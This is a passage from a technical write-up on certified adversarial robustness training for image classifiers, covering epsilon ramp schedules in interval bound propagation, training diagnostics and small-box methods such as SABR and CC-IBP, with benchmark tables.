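β = the same comparison using squared distances from the layer's average centre, without the minus sign

balance penalty = average over hidden layers of max(0, 1 − 2·min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, 1 − 2·min(β, 1/β))

If the active neurons' centres add up to 10 and the inactive ones' to −40, then α is 0.25 and the layer adds 0.5 to the penalty. Because the penalty compares the sizes of these sums rather than the number of neurons in each group, a few strongly active neurons can offset many weakly inactive ones. Shi and colleagues apply it only when a layer has at least one active and one inactive neuron.

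The complete loss is

L = worst-case loss + λ · (tightness penalty + balance penalty)

λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε / target radius)

Because λ depends on the radius, a smoothed ramp keeps the penalties strong for longer. If the early part follows a fourth power, λ is still 92% of its starting value a quarter of the way through the ramp and 62% halfway through. λ reaches zero at the target radius, so the full-radius phase minimises the worst-case loss alone. Shi and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.1 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, values from 0.1 to 2 gave verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, so λ₀ does not need precise tuning.

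### Twenty ramp epochs or eighty

Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two schedules, 1+20+49 and 1+80+79 epochs. The table gives CNN-7's verified error, averaged over five runs, at each step as they added their changes. Standard deviations range from 0.10 to 0.49 percentage points.

| Changes to IBP training | 20 ramp epochs, 70 in total | 80 ramp epochs, 160 in total | Improvement |
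|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 70.18% | 69.43% | 0.75 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% | 1.91 |
| Batch normalisation in every layer ("plain IBP") | 69.88% | 67.01% | 2.87 |
| Plain IBP + initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% | 1.97 |
| Plain IBP + initialisation + tightness penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% | 2.22 |
| Plain IBP + initialisation + balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% | 2.92 |
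| Plain IBP + both penalties | 69.29% | 66.34% | 2.95 |
| Full method | 68.81% | 65.58% | 3.23 |

The full method loses 3.23 points when the schedule is shortened from 80 epochs to 20, slightly more than the 2.87 that plain IBP loses. It also loses more than plain IBP on the two other architectures tested, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, which add shortcut connections between layers. The full method with the short schedule does worse than plain IBP with the long one. The three changes improve the results at both lengths, but they do not replace a long ramp.

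On the long schedule, batch normalisation lowers the verified error by 2.42 points, most of the total reduction of 3.85. On the short schedule, it contributes only 0.30 of 1.37 points. Without batch normalisation, the longer schedule hardly helps. IBP initialisation alone slightly worsens the result on the long schedule. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller ordinary values hinder training early in the ramp, when the task is still close to ordinary classification. IBP initialisation does help once both penalties are present.

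The network without any of the three changes had a verified error of 69.43% after an 80-epoch ramp, lower than the 71.22% that Zhang and colleagues obtained for IBP after a 1,600-epoch ramp. The comparison is rough because the two teams' code and settings differ in other ways, but it suggests that the early ramps were much longer than IBP needed, and that Shi and colleagues could have saved most of the epochs without changing the method.

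Their full method took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card for 160 epochs, compared with 2.4 hours for plain IBP and 3.0 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. The penalties raised the time per ramp epoch from 54.8 to 64.0 seconds and added no time after the ramp. The full method cut total computation by a factor of about 22 compared with the 2,000-epoch schedule of Xu and colleagues.

Short schedules hurt some other methods more. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a verified error of 69.67% after 160 epochs, worse than plain IBP, although Xu and colleagues had obtained 66.62% with 2,000. Shi and colleagues also shortened the schedule of an ℓ∞-distance network from 800 epochs to 160, keeping its phases in proportion. Its verified error was 68.44%, compared with a published 64.90%. A ramp length that works for plain IBP may therefore be too short for a method that starts with linear bounds or changes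 the neurons gradually.

### Separating the ramp from total training time

The CIFAR-10 results do not show how much the ramp length matters, because the two schedules also differ in total length. With the 80-epoch ramp, the network trains for 160 epochs instead of 70, with 79 epochs at the full radius instead of 49. It also trains for 20 epochs after the last learning-rate drop instead of 10. Any of these differences could lower the verified error. A 160-epoch schedule with a 20-epoch ramp (1+20+139) and the same learning-rate drops as the longer schedule would separate the effects, but Shi and colleagues do not report one.

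Their TinyImageNet runs at 1/255 do keep the total number of epochs fixed at 80. The table lists the plain IBP results for CNN-7 alongside those for the full method and the two other architectures, all from single runs.

| Network and method | Verified error, 10 ramp epochs | Verified error, 20 ramp epochs | Standard error, 10 ramp epochs | Standard error, 20 ramp epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, plain IBP | 82.92% | 82.84% | 75.50% | 74.68% |
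| CNN-7, full method | 82.45% | 82.36% | 75.20% | 74.29% |
| Wide-ResNet, plain IBP | 83.00% | 83.17% | 75.89% | 75.65% |
| Wide-ResNet, full method | 82.49% | 82.75% | 74.90% | 74.59% |
| ResNeXt, plain IBP | 87.15% | 87.10% | 82.39% | 81.72% |
| ResNeXt, full method | 85.77% | 85.78% | 80.20% | 78.91% |

Doubling the ramp moved the verified error up or down by at most 0.26 points, while the standard error fell in all six cases, by 0.24 to 1.29 points. With the total training length fixed, the longer ramp seems to have improved accuracy on unperturbed images without affecting certification much, probably because the network spends more of its training at small radii, where it can keep useful features with little penalty. Results were less consistent for CROWN-IBP, whose verified error with the longer ramp fell from 89.11% to 86.43% on ResNeXt but rose by about half a point on CNN-7.

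These results are consistent with the ones on CIFAR-10, because the target radius is eight times smaller. A 10-epoch ramp to 1/255 raises the radius by an average of 0.1/255 per epoch, the same as the 80-epoch ramp to 8/255 and a quarter as much as the 20-epoch ramp on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet also has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, so for the same batch size and increase per epoch, its radius grows half as much per step. Both TinyImageNet ramps may already have been slow enough that slowing them further could not help much.

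However, the pace does not carry over between datasets. On MNIST, Shi and colleagues raise the radius to 0.4 in 20 epochs, or about 5/255 per epoch, and plain IBP reaches a verified error of 12.03%. With batches of 256 images, this ramp takes about 4,700 steps. Morawiecki and colleagues saw plain IBP fail with a ramp only slightly shorter, at about 4,000 steps. The setups differ in network, ramp shape, use of batch normalisation and limit on gradient size, any of which could explain the different outcomes. A minimum ramp length therefore applies only to a particular training setup.

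For plain IBP, a ramp epoch takes as long as a full-radius epoch, so moving epochs from one phase to the other doesn't change the training time. The best way to test a ramp length is therefore to vary it while keeping the total number of epochs and the learning-rate drops fixed. Each setting needs several runs, because the standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 is often about 0.3 points.

### Schedules and scores after careful tuning

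In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retrained IBP and several later methods in a common code base with tuned settings. All the certified methods use CNN-7, IBP initialisation, batch normalisation and the fading penalties. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, one clean epoch comes before the ramp.

| Dataset and radius | Ramp epochs | Total epochs | Learning rate drops after epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 70 | 50 and 60 |
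| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 | 160 | 120 and 140 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 120 | 240 | 200 and 220 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 160 | 120 and 140 |

The paper prints 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 ramps, but the order of the total lengths shows that the 80-epoch ramp belongs to 2/255.

Mao and colleagues tuned the penalty on absolute weight size, the weight of the clean loss and, in some settings, the training radius. They did not tune the ramp length, so their schedules are well-tested defaults that have not been shown to be optimal. For IBP, they found that the best clean-loss weight was zero in every setting, whereas Gowal and colleagues had found that ending with a weight of 0.5 worked well.

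The next table compares certified accuracy before and after this work. For each setting, it shows the best of four later methods, which mix interval bounds with attacks or apply the bounds to a smaller region.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, published | IBP, tuned | Best later method, published | Best later method, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% |
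| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

At large radii, tuning explains most of the progress later papers reported over IBP. With tuning, the best later method's lead shrinks from 0.52 to 0.15 points on MNIST at 0.3, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The remaining lead on CIFAR-10 could be chance, since the standard deviation for IBP over three runs is 0.28 points. The later methods still classify more unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly at this radius, with 54.28% for the best and 48.51% for IBP.

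Most of the progress at small radii is real. The lead shrinks only from 10.39 to 8.42 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 8.22 to 7.91 points on TinyImageNet.

Extending the IBP ramp beyond 80 epochs probably helps very little at 8/255. Shi and colleagues averaged a certified accuracy of 34.42% with an 80-epoch ramp, and CTBENCH averages 34.99% with a 120-epoch ramp. The gain is less than 0.6 points, even though the CTBENCH network also benefits from further tuning and a more exact verifier.

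The largest gain for IBP, 3.14 points at 2/255, came without a longer ramp. More than half of it comes from the verifier, since interval bounds alone certify 54.22% of the test images for the tuned network and the exact verifier raises this to 55.99%. The choice of run also matters, since this main result is higher than the three-run average of 55.32%.

On TinyImageNet, the ramp is four times as long as the longest one Shi and colleagues tried, and IBP's certified accuracy rises by 1.95 points. Without the penalty on absolute weight size, it would be 19.04%, so the penalty accounts for about 0.8 points of the gain. The longer ramp may account for some of the rest, but so may the verifier and the corrected batch normalisation described below.

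For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of their code from that of the settings. The published settings gave 93.18% in their code, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. One change was to the final radius, which was 0.4 in Shi and colleagues' training for this target and is 0.3 in CTBENCH, so training beyond the target radius is not always best on MNIST. Mao and colleagues warn that this separation is only approximate, because their code makes new settings possible. It corrects implementations that changed the batch normalisation statistics several times within one training step, which had prevented training with a mixture of clean and worst-case loss.

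The choice of code can affect certified accuracy more than any change in ramp length reported here. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer network with both their own code and an earlier paper's, using the settings tuned for CNN-7. The IBP network reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% with their code and 81.81% with the earlier code. A team should therefore check that its own code reproduces a paper's result before using that paper's ramp length.

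CTBENCH also casts some doubt on the reason for the balance penalty. On MNIST at 0.1, two of the later methods had fewer active neurons than IBP on unperturbed images but higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, the same methods had more active neurons than IBP. A good ramp may therefore need to preserve the neurons that are useful at a given radius rather than maintain a fixed balance between active and inactive ones. Mao and colleagues suggest better ramps as a way to do this.

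Work on tuning has continued with CTRAIN, another library for certified training, which Kaulen and Hoos released in 2025. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) builds on CTRAIN and uses multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, an automated search for settings that balance several goals, such as clean and certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

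## Faults during the ramp and how to detect them

During a ramp, a network trains for many epochs at radii much smaller than the one at which it will be certified. In *Rethinking Training Schedules for Verifiably Robust Networks*, Go, Byun and Kim (2021) argue that the network fits these small radii early in the ramp and that the resulting weights hinder learning at larger ones. They call this low epsilon overfitting, observe it in both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and attribute it to the growing radius itself.

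### How training at small radii could do harm

Go and colleagues report that the problem can give poor results even for a simple linear classifier. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The first feature is always 0.1·y. The second is 0.5·y for nine images in ten and −0.5·y for the tenth. With weights w₁ and w₂, the certified margin is

m = y·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂|)

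The first feature alone classifies every image correctly, so training near ε = 0 gives it a large weight. At ε = 0.3, a perturbation can reverse the first feature's sign, and only the second feature is still useful.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Correct at ε = 0 | Certified at ε = 0.3 | Average certified loss at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 2), after training near ε = 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.82 |
| (0, 0), before training | none | 0% | 0.69 |
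| (0, 2), close to the best at ε = 0.3 | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |

At ε = 0.3, the weights learned with ε near zero are much worse than zero weights. The certified loss of a linear classifier is convex, so training for long enough reaches the same solution from either start, but it takes longer from the learned weights. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001 it needs about 20,000 steps to bring w₁ from 20 back to zero, and ten times as many at 0.0001. A ramp starts this correction once ε passes 0.1, where the first feature becomes harmful. A long clean phase followed by an early learning-rate drop would therefore be the worst combination.

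A deep network's loss is not convex, so a bad start could do permanent damage. But a deep network's intervals also explode at the full radius, while a linear classifier's do not. The linear example therefore shows the drawback of a ramp without its main benefit, which is to limit this explosion.

### Mixing radii within a batch

As a remedy, Go and colleagues propose BatchMix, which trains on several radii within each batch. They report that it improves both IBP and CROWN-IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Go, Park and Kim (2020) describe an earlier version in *Improving the Performance of Certified Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* and test it with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.4. They argue that an ordinary ramp prepares the network only for the current radius, not for the larger ones that follow.

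They first gave half of each batch the current radius and the other half a radius larger by a fixed offset, capped at 0.4. These are the results for the largest of Gowal and colleagues' three networks:

| Offset | Standard error | Verified error | Change in verified error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary ramp) | 2.27% | 15.55% | none |
| 0.05 | 2.43% | 15.47% | −0.08 |
| 0.10 | 2.18% | 14.52% | −1.03 |
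| 0.15 | 2.17% | 14.19% | −1.36 |
| 0.20 | 2.16% | 14.96% | −0.59 |
| 0.25 | 2.12% | 14.37% | −1.18 |
| 0.30 | 3.50% | 17.42% | +1.87 |
| 0.35 | 3.57% | 17.33% | +1.78 |
| 0.40 | 3.68% | 17.06% | +1.51 |

Their final method keeps half the batch at the current radius and puts an eighth at each of the four offsets from 0.10 to 0.25. This lowered the verified error from 15.55% to 13.77% on the large network and from 17.93% to 16.97% on the small one. All images have the same radius after the 50-epoch ramp, so the difference arose during the ramp and persisted through the remaining 140 of the 200 epochs. This supports the claim that the ramp can have lasting effects.

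The size of the gain is less certain. Go and colleagues report no repeated runs and chose the offsets using results on the test images. Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.7 percentage points at ε = 0.4. If IBP varies by a similar amount, the gain of 1.78 points on the large network is probably real, and the gain of 0.96 points on the small one could be partly chance. Differences between implementations are larger. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small architecture with IBP, they got verified errors of 23.40% to 26.81%, against 17.93% for the ordinary ramp here.

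The cause of the gain is also unclear, because mixing in larger radii makes the average radius grow sooner. The four offsets put the batch average about 0.09 ahead of the ordinary ramp until the cap takes effect, or about 11 epochs of a linear 50-epoch ramp. The paper does not include an ordinary ramp with the same average radius, which would show whether the mixture itself helps.

None of this justifies removing the ramp. Go and colleagues say that training at the target radius without one often diverges, and their method still raises the radius gradually for half of each batch. The bottom row of the table shows what happens with less of a ramp. With an offset of 0.40, half of each batch trained at the full radius as soon as the ten-epoch clean phase ended. The network still learned, but its verified error was 1.51 points higher than with an ordinary ramp.

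If small radii did serious harm, longer ramps should give worse networks when the total training time is fixed. The closest test of this is the TinyImageNet runs in the previous section, where doubling the ramp changed IBP's verified error by at most 0.26 points. However, the target radius was only 1/255, so the early and late radii differed little and any harm would have been hard to detect. *Rethinking training schedules for verifiably robust neural networks*, a master's thesis (Go, 2022), repeats the claim about low epsilon overfitting, but no other group appears to have published a test of it.

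The objection is plausible but weakly supported. One can test it by shortening the clean phase, keeping everything else fixed, and giving the saved epochs to the full-radius phase. If verified error at the target radius is lower across several runs, the original schedule kept the radius near zero for too long.

### Signs of trouble in the logs

Most faults are visible long before the ramp ends if the log records the right quantities. At each epoch, it should contain ε, the clean and worst-case losses separately, the standard error, the verified error, the share of inactive neurons in each layer, and the ratio of the last layer's interval width to the input's.

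| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at the share of the largest class | The network gives a constant answer | Lengthen the ramp |
| Standard error is normal, but verified error stays near 100% even at the current ε | The intervals are not narrowing | Lower the final weight of the clean loss |
| The loss jumps within a few steps as ε rises | The radius or the weights change too much in one step | Update ε at every step, then limit the gradient |
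| The share of inactive neurons keeps growing, and whole layers approach 100% | Training narrows the intervals by switching neurons off | Put batch normalisation after every hidden layer |
| Standard error rises and stays high after the last learning-rate drop | Training has discarded useful features to narrow the intervals | Raise the final weight of the clean loss |

A network that gives the same answer for every input has an accuracy of 11.35% on the MNIST test set, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. The losses can confirm this fault, since the clean and worst-case losses are equal when the output does not depend on the input and its intervals have zero width. Both settle near ln 10, or 2.30, with ten equally common classes, and near 5.30 with 200. If this happens in the clean phase, the ramp is not the cause, and the learning rate and data pipeline are worth checking. If it happens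 during the ramp, it is best to stop the run at once, because increasing the radius makes it harder for the network to recover.

If a longer ramp would take too much compute, a clean loss early in the ramp may help. Zhang and colleagues compared ramps of 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10 across many architectures. With short ramps, IBP without a clean loss did not converge reliably on every architecture.

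The plateau is easy to confuse with a collapse, because verified error is near its maximum in both. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 architectures, one IBP network had a verified error of 97.93% but a standard error of only 54.12%, about the same as the median network's, so it had learned to classify without becoming certifiable. The weight of its clean loss fell only to 0.5. In the runs where that weight fell to zero, the worst of the same eight architectures had a verified error of 74.38%. This single failure suggests that a heavily weighted clean loss can hide a stalled ramp. Morawiecki and colleagues' run at 4/255 stalled in a similar way. If the clean loss already has no weight at the end, the next options are a slower ramp or a penalty on wide intervals.

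A jump in the loss can come from the increase in radius or from the weight update. To tell which, one can compute the loss on one batch at the old and the new radius, using the weights from just before the jump. If the loss jumps with the weights fixed, the increase in radius is too large for intervals this wide. Otherwise the weight update caused the jump, and a gradient limit or a lower learning rate should help. With the 3,000-fold amplification calculated earlier for an untrained network, raising ε by 0.4/255 at once increases the half-width at the last hidden layer by 4.7. Spreading the same increase over the 391 steps of a CIFAR-10 epoch with batches of 128 adds 0.012 per step. With linear relaxations, the loss can also jump when neither the radius increase nor the weight update is large, because the bounds are discontinuous.

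About 76% of neurons were inactive in the best networks that Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, so a high share is not in itself a fault. The trend in that share and its distribution across layers matter more. Counting the neurons that are inactive for every image in a large sample also helps, because they receive no gradient. Both parts of batch normalisation help keep neurons active. When Shi and colleagues tested them separately, shifting each neuron's average to zero left 84.73% of neurons inactive and rescaling alone left 80.40%, compared with 90.57% for neither. Each part alone lowered the verified error by about two points, roughly half as much as both together.

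Some rise in standard error is normal, and published results indicate how much to expect. Shi and colleagues' method, using an 80-epoch ramp on CIFAR-10 for every target radius, ended with standard errors of 33.16% at 2/255, 51.72% at 8/255 and 63.35% at 16/255. So a standard error of 52% would be poor for a target of 2/255 but good for 16/255.

If the error is too high for its radius, the final weight of the clean loss matters more than the initial one. Zhang and colleagues compared three settings for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using their largest network:

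| Weight of the clean loss during the ramp | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 59.41% | 71.22% |
| From 1 to 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 49.01% | 72.68% |

Keeping half the weight on the clean loss lowered standard error by more than nine points and raised verified error by about two. This is the opposite of the change recommended for a plateau, so keeping that weight is worthwhile only when the intervals are narrowing properly.

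### Verified error at the current and target radius

Verified error at the current ε usually rises during a healthy ramp. Training improves the network, but increasing ε makes the test harder, and the second effect is often larger.

Measuring verified error at the target radius keeps the test fixed, but early in the ramp even a healthy network may have a verified error of 100%, so the log also needs the verified error at the current radius. The following table uses invented numbers to show a healthy run on CIFAR-10 with one clean epoch, an 80-epoch smoothed ramp and 79 epochs at the full radius.

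| Epoch | ε | Worst-case loss at current ε | Standard error | Verified error at current ε | Verified error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.30 | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.6/255 | 1.25 | 38% | 47% | 100% |
| 41 | 3.1/255 | 1.60 | 43% | 58% | 93% |
| 61 | 5.5/255 | 1.78 | 49% | 64% | 76% |
| 81 | 8/255 | 1.95 | 54% | 71% | 71% |
| 160 | 8/255 | 1.85 | 52% | 66% | 66% |

Between epochs 61 and 81, verified error rises by seven points at the current ε but falls by five at the target radius. Anyone watching only the error at the current ε might stop a run that is going well. In a stalled run, verified error at the current ε would approach 100% soon after the ramp began, and the last column would stay at 100%.

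Curves at the current ε are still useful for comparing two runs at the same epoch if the runs share a schedule. Both measurements should use the bounds that will certify the finished network. For example, a CROWN-IBP run that ends with pure interval bounds should log interval bounds from the start. Interval bounds take little enough compute to calculate at both radii every epoch.

### Choosing a checkpoint

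Training programs often save the network with the lowest loss. In the invented run, that network comes from epoch 21 and has zero certified accuracy at 8/255. Choosing the network with the lowest verified error at the current ε is no better, since it selects the one from epoch 1.

The total training loss is misleading even apart from the radius, because the weights of its terms change during the ramp. Weight shifts from the clean loss to the worst-case loss, which is usually larger, and this pushes the total up. The penalties introduced by Shi and colleagues fade during the ramp, which pushes the total down. At their usual strength of 0.5, these penalties can add as much as 1.5 to the loss at the start of the ramp and add nothing at the end. The total can therefore fall just because the penalties have faded.

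Automatic rules based on the loss fail for the same reason. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss has not improved for several epochs, can end a healthy run mid-ramp. A rule that lowers the learning rate when the loss stops falling can do so while the weights still need to adapt to larger radii. Both rules should stay off until the full-radius phase.

Within the full-radius phase, the best checkpoint is the one with the lowest verified error at the target radius. This error should be measured on images held out from the training set, because choosing a checkpoint on the test images makes the final result look too good. Saving the last network is a reasonable alternative and needs no held-out images.

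### What to report about a scheduled run

Several published comparisons are hard to interpret because a paper omitted one setting. A report on a scheduled run should state the following:

- The lengths of the clean phase, the ramp and the full-radius phase, in epochs, with the batch size, the ramp's shape and the learning-rate drops.
- The final training radius as well as the target radius, and the pixel scale for both. Zhang and colleagues noted that the 2018 IBP paper did not explicitly mention the 10% surplus in its CIFAR-10 training.
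- Every term in the loss and how its weight changes. An unreported adversarial loss accounted for about five points of that paper's verified error at 8/255.
- The verifier and its time limit. Zhang and colleagues measured a verified error of 73.34% for one IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with interval bounds, 82.68% with CROWN and 91.44% with Wong and Kolter's method.
- The number of random seeds, with the mean and standard deviation. The best of Shi and colleagues' five CIFAR-10 runs had a verified error of 65.03%, against an average of 65.58%, so the best run alone would exaggerate a small gain.
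- The number of failed runs. Leaving them out makes an unstable schedule look reliable.
- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the images used to apply it.
- A control with the same total number of epochs and the same learning-rate drops. For a claim about ramp length, only the split between the ramp and the full-radius phase should differ. For a method that mixes radii, a second control should match the average radius at each step.

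## Training on a smaller region than the one to be certified

A ramp uses small radii only on the way to the target, but since 2022 several methods have kept the bounded region small, or given the interval bounds little weight in the loss, until training ends. The finished network must still resist every perturbation up to the target radius, so these methods use attacks to represent the rest of the region. At small target radii, they reach much higher accuracy than plain IBP. Most of them also ramp ε, even when the bounded region stays small.

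### A small box around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. It adds one setting, λ, which is the size of the bounded box as a fraction of the full perturbation region. For each training image, SABR does the following:

1. An eight-step PGD attack searches the full region of radius ε for a point with a high loss.
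2. SABR sets the half-width of the box to λ·ε.
3. It centres the box on the attack's point, first moving that point back towards the image if the box would otherwise stick out of the region. No pixel of the centre may differ from the image by more than (1 − λ)·ε.
4. IBP propagates this box alone, and the worst-case logits go into cross-entropy as usual.

With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.4, the half-width is 3.2/255 and the centre may be up to 4.8/255 away from the image. For a pixel with the value 100 on the 8-bit scale, the full region runs from 92 to 108. The box depends on where the attack moves the pixel:

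| Attack moves the pixel to | Centre of the box | Box covers |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 104.8 | 101.6 to 108 |
| 103 | 103 | 99.8 to 106.2 |
| 92 | 95.2 | 92 to 98.4 |

The box always covers 6.4 of the 16 steps for each pixel value, a fraction of 0.4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the box fills 0.4³⁰⁷² of the region's volume, or about 1 part in 10¹²²².

The two-neuron example from the first section shows how this tightens the bound. At ε = 0.08, the true worst margin is 0.08 and IBP's lower bound is −0.08. A successful attack finds the worst input, (0.52, 0.48). With λ = 0.4, the half-width is 0.032 and the centre moves back to (0.552, 0.448), where the margin is 0.208. The IBP bound falls by 6 per unit of half-width, so the bound over the small box is 0.208 − 6 · 0.032 = 0.016. For any λ, the bound is

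0.4 − (4 + 2λ)·ε

At λ = 0 this is the margin at the point the attack found, and at λ = 1 it is the plain IBP bound. In this linear case, the looseness is proportional to λ.

In a trained ReLU network the reduction is larger. Interval widths grow in proportion to the radius only while the centres of the neurons' intervals are spread symmetrically around zero, as in an untrained network. After training, more centres are negative, and Müller and colleagues prove that the average width after a ReLU then grows faster than the width before it. Suppose that three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the rest between 0 and 1. For a half-width r of at most 1, their formula gives an average half-width after the ReLU of

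r/4 + r²/8

The output is 0.375 for r = 1 and 0.026 for r = 0.1. Shrinking the interval by a factor of 10 therefore shrinks the output by a factor of 14, and the extra reduction compounds over the layers.

### Why a small radius alone is not enough

Stopping an ordinary ramp early would also leave a small box at the end of training, but its centre would be the unperturbed image. Müller and colleagues tested how much the position matters on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with λ = 0.05. They certified the first 1,000 test images:

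| Position of the box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around a PGD attack (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Around a random point in the region | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Around the unperturbed image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

The last row is effectively plain IBP at a training radius of 0.1/255. This method certifies less than half as many images as SABR, although both use boxes of the same size. The attack therefore accounts for much of the network's robustness at the target radius, while the box makes that robustness provable.

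Müller and colleagues also replaced the interval bounds inside the box with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. Certified accuracy fell to 56.7%, so tighter bounds can make training worse even in a very small box.

### Why the final proof needs a stronger verifier

SABR's loss is no longer a sound upper bound on the worst loss, because the worst perturbation may be outside the box. In the two-neuron example, suppose a poor attack returns (0.52, 0.32) instead of the true worst input. The box's centre is then (0.552, 0.352), and the lower bound on the margin is 0.112, which gives a loss of 0.64. The true worst margin is 0.08, which gives a loss of 0.65.

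A separate verifier checks the whole region after training, so training on a smaller region does not weaken the finished network's certificate. But training never directly narrows the intervals for the whole region, so interval bounds may be too loose to certify a network that is robust. Müller and colleagues use branch and bound, which starts from tighter bounds. If these are inconclusive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. It can keep splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

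Branch and bound becomes more necessary as the box shrinks. At λ = 1, it certified almost the same share of images as interval bounds. As λ fell, the share certified by interval bounds dropped quickly. The share certified by branch and bound first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell once the training no longer made them easy enough to verify.

Some of the computation therefore moves from training to verification. Training a CIFAR-10 network with SABR took about 7 hours on one graphics card, and verifying the test set took about 28 hours.

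SABR constrains a network less than plain IBP training does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.9% of the SABR network's neurons were active on unperturbed images, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training. Over the full perturbation region, 3.67% of the SABR network's neurons were unstable, compared with 1.18% for IBP and 65.5% for PGD. The SABR network therefore has almost as many active neurons as the PGD network, but far fewer that the verifier may need to split.

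Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of interval bounds depended more on the size of the propagated box than on the radius to be certified. Methods that propagated small boxes ended with looser bounds than plain IBP but higher certified accuracy, so a network does not need near-exact interval bounds to be provably robust.

### Mixing attack and interval losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get a similar effect without shrinking the region. They bound the full region with IBP, but give the IBP result a fixed weight α and the result of an attack the remaining weight.

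CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins before computing the loss:

m = (1 − α) · (margin at the attack's point) + α · (IBP lower bound)

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses:

L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attack's point) + α · (IBP loss)

The mixture resembles the κ-weighted loss of 2018, but it uses the attacked image instead of the clean one and keeps the weight constant instead of changing it during the ramp. De Palma and colleagues report that the attack is crucial for good certified accuracy, especially at radius 2/255.

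In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.08, CC-IBP with α = 0.4 gives 0.6 · 0.08 − 0.4 · 0.08 = 0.016, the same as SABR's bound for λ = 0.4. The two methods agree whenever the network is linear over the region and the attack ends in one of the region's corners. In other networks they can differ, because the width of SABR's box can shrink more than proportionally as λ decreases.

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP differ most when the interval bound is very loose. Suppose there are two classes, the margin under attack is 5, the IBP bound on the margin is −100, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP's mixed margin is 3.95, which gives a loss of 0.02. MTL-IBP's loss is about 1.01, almost all of it from the interval term. MTL-IBP therefore keeps training the network to narrow its intervals on images that already resist the attack, and it usually needs a smaller α. On CIFAR-10, the tuned values of α were 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004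 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, and 0.5 for both at 8/255.

SABR's best settings follow the same pattern, with λ = 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the verifier. Branch and bound works well for small perturbations but is less effective for large ones, so networks trained for large radii have to be easier to verify.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why these losses work. Müller and colleagues argue that a small box approximates the true worst loss more accurately than either an attack or a full box. On a small MNIST network, for which they could compute the exact worst margins, SABR's estimates were closer on average. De Palma and colleagues tested whether a closer estimate also gives a better network. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of α or λ and approximated the worst loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin. The most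 accurate losses did not produce the best networks. The loss that produced the best network was above the approximated worst loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" attributes good performance to a loss that can move smoothly from the attack loss to the IBP loss through one setting, and to careful tuning of that setting. Its results support this, because SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP perform about equally well after similar tuning.

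TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in a separate 2023 paper, splits the network into two parts. IBP bounds the first layers, and a PGD attack inside the resulting box estimates the worst loss through the remaining layers. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel. STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes, is slow to train. In the timings that De Palma and colleagues collected, STAPS took 39 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and CC-IBP took 5 hours, although on different hardware.

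### Results at small and large radii

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, as published between 2021 and 2024:

| Dataset and radius | Plain IBP | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
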